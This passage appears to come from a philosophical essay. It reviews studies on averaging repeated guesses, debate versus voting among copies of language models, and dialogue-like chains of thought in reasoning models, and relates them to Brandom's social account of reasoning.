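One person can also average guesses by answering the same question twice. In 2008, the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight questions, then unexpectedly asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after three weeks. But a person's second guess draws on much the same knowledge as her first, so the errors in her two guesses are usually more strongly correlated than the errors in two different people's guesses.

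Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether people could weaken this correlation on purpose. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Later, some students simply guessed again, while the others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate based on those reasons. Averaging each student's two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 per cent for those who simply guessed again and by 4.1 per cent for those who looked for reasons. Averaging a student's first guess with another student's reduced it by 7.1 per cent.

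Arguing against oneself improved guesses by about half as much as a second person's opinion did, though the difference was statistically uncertain. The students who looked for reasons also had a financial incentive to make bold second guesses, because only the better of their two guesses counted towards a prize. Some of their gain may have come from their willingness to give a different number rather than from finding good objections.

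A much larger data set shows how little a person can gain by guessing again. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed 1.2 million guesses about the number of objects in a container at Dutch casinos. The correlation between a player's first two guesses was over 0.8 when she made them at the same time and about 0.5 when she waited several weeks. Averaging a player's guesses also helped more after a wait. But players chose when to guess and could talk to each other in the meantime, and an earlier preregistered replication study found no benefit from waiting.

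Van Dolder and van den Assem divided the errors into one that all players shared, each player's own persistent tendency, and random variation between her guesses. The persistent tendencies had about twice the variance of the random variation. Leaving the shared error aside, the correlation between one player's guesses is then about two thirds, so even an unlimited number of her guesses would leave two thirds of the variance. Averaging just two people's guesses would leave half. (For players who typically waited more than six days between guesses, an unlimited number was worth between 1.9 and 2.5 people, partly because their guesses improved.)

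Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. In the third competition, the geometric mean of 407,622 guesses was 86 per cent too high, even though this kind of average limits the influence of wild overestimates.

An argument might remove such an error. If Ann notices that the container has a false bottom and tells the other players, they can all correct their guesses, whereas averaging would give her guess no more weight than anyone else's. She can notice the false bottom on her own, but someone who starts from different assumptions may be more likely to look for it.

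### Debates between copies of a model

Researchers can control the comparison better with language models because they can make many copies of the same model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. On six tasks, including arithmetic and judging chess moves, debate did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reflected on its own answer. But a debate also produces many more answers than a single attempt, and the extra answers might help even if the copies never read one another's.

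Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They had five copies of a model answer questions from seven tests, then took the most common answer either before any discussion or after two, three or five rounds of debate. They also tried three ways of arranging which copies read which answers. The table shows average accuracy across the tests.

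| Model | One copy alone | Vote without debate | Best form of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

Voting outperformed debate even though it needed only five answers, while two rounds of debate needed fifteen. In one arithmetic test, a vote by the Qwen copies was right 99 per cent of the time without debate, but only 67 per cent of the time after three rounds in which every copy read every answer. One copy alone was right 81 per cent of the time.

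Debate did slightly better than voting in a few cases. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to answer as a doctor, a psychologist and so on, debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions and voting 82.4. With a similar set of roles on school mathematics, however, voting scored 93.7 per cent and debate 89.0.

Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a mathematical model of debate. Suppose each copy starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one to the weight of an answer each time it appears. On average, three of the five answers are right and two are wrong, so the weights become 9 and 6, and the probability is still 0.6. In a single debate, the probability can rise to 11/15 (about 0.73) if all five answers are right, or fall to 7/15 (about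 0.47) if only one is, but its expected value stays at 0.6. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value is always its present value a martingale.

The model also suggests why debate can make a final vote less useful. Once the copies have influenced each other, their errors are more correlated, so five votes contain less independent information than before.

This proof assumes that a copy counts the answers it reads and ignores the reasons behind them. If people had treated the card problem this way, the argument for turning over the 7 would rarely have spread. So the proof can't show that debate is useless for reasoners who can tell good arguments from bad ones. But in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which suggests that these two small models weren't very good at doing this. Models that tend to adopt whatever a user says may well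 do the same with what another copy says.

Choi and colleagues also tried locking in a copy's answer as soon as it was right, which they could do only because they knew the answers. Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83 per cent, so the copies had often reached a right answer during the debate and then abandoned it. But any reasoner that gets several attempts and keeps every success will improve, even without discussion.

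### Several voices in one chain of thought

A newer model often produces something like a debate without a second copy to argue with. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared the working of two such models with that of ordinary chatbots on 8,262 problems. Another language model counted how often each text contained a question and its answer, a change of perspective, a conflict between views or a reconciliation of them.

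After adjusting for text length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than the related DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. Its reasoning on a chemistry problem included the objection "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on the same problem contained no objections, and its answer was wrong. R1's reasoning resembled conversation more on harder problems.

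To find out whether this style helps, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from R1. They identified a pattern that becomes active mostly in conversations, at words such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles. A typical puzzle was to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy from 27.1 to 23.8 per cent.

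This shows that the pattern affects accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening a randomly chosen pattern linked to conversation was only about 4 points more effective than strengthening an unrelated one. The "Oh!" pattern also made the model compare its results with the target about six more times per puzzle, so surprise may have helped by prompting the model to check its work. Davidson's coin example also connects surprise with discovering a mistake, and it involves only one person.

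Kim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on number puzzles. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, but over 250 training steps the model also questioned and contradicted itself more often, as its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. In another experiment, they first trained some copies of the model on worked solutions written as dialogues and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. After 40 steps of further training, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles and the others 28 per cent. With a small Llama model, the dialogue-trained copies solved 40 per cent after 150 steps and the others 18 per cent. But a Qwen model without this preparation eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so the dialogues mainly sped up Qwen's learning.

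Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain of thought is a simulated group or one mind simulating a group. They checked that their judging model could estimate the number of speakers in transcripts of human debates with the names removed. But those debates really had several speakers. A judge might also divide Ann's notebook between a hasty observer and a careful checker, even though Ann is one person.

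*DialogueReason* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in dialogue and proposes dividing one reasoner into characters that look for analogies, counterexamples and so on. This may be a good way to organise a search for errors, but it doesn't add another person.

Brandom's test for a single subject also favours counting the whole chain as one reasoner. When R1 writes "not benzene", it can't leave the earlier assumption in place as somebody else's opinion, because both have to contribute to one answer. The voices in the chain are like the past selves in Ann's notebook, whose mistakes she has to correct. They also come from the same weights and share most of their errors, so we should expect their disagreements to correct fewer errors than disagreements between independent reasoners.

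A defender of the social view can reply that the model learned to object from text in which people object to one another. That is probably true, since training on puzzles can only strengthen habits the model already shows occasionally. Massolo and colleagues describe a similar view of humans, that solitary reasoning is a social practice people have internalised. Briscoe could accept this about both humans and models, because it concerns where the ability came from. We could test whether the model's ability comes from such text by pretraining a model on text without dialogue or argument, then rewarding it only for correct answers. If it began to withdraw its own earlier steps, it wouldn't have learned to do so from examples of people correcting each other.

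Even a decisive result about whether discussion improves accuracy wouldn't settle whether objective content depends on exchanging reasons with others. To report that 91 per cent of people got the card problem wrong on their own, a psychologist has to assume that their solitary answers were already correct or incorrect. The same is true of an answer from a single copy of a model before a debate, so the benefits of discussion can't show that lone reasoners have no objective content. A solitary success couldn't refute Brandom either, because the students had been talking to other people all their lives and the models had learned from human text. He can say that both used an ability that exists only among speakers.
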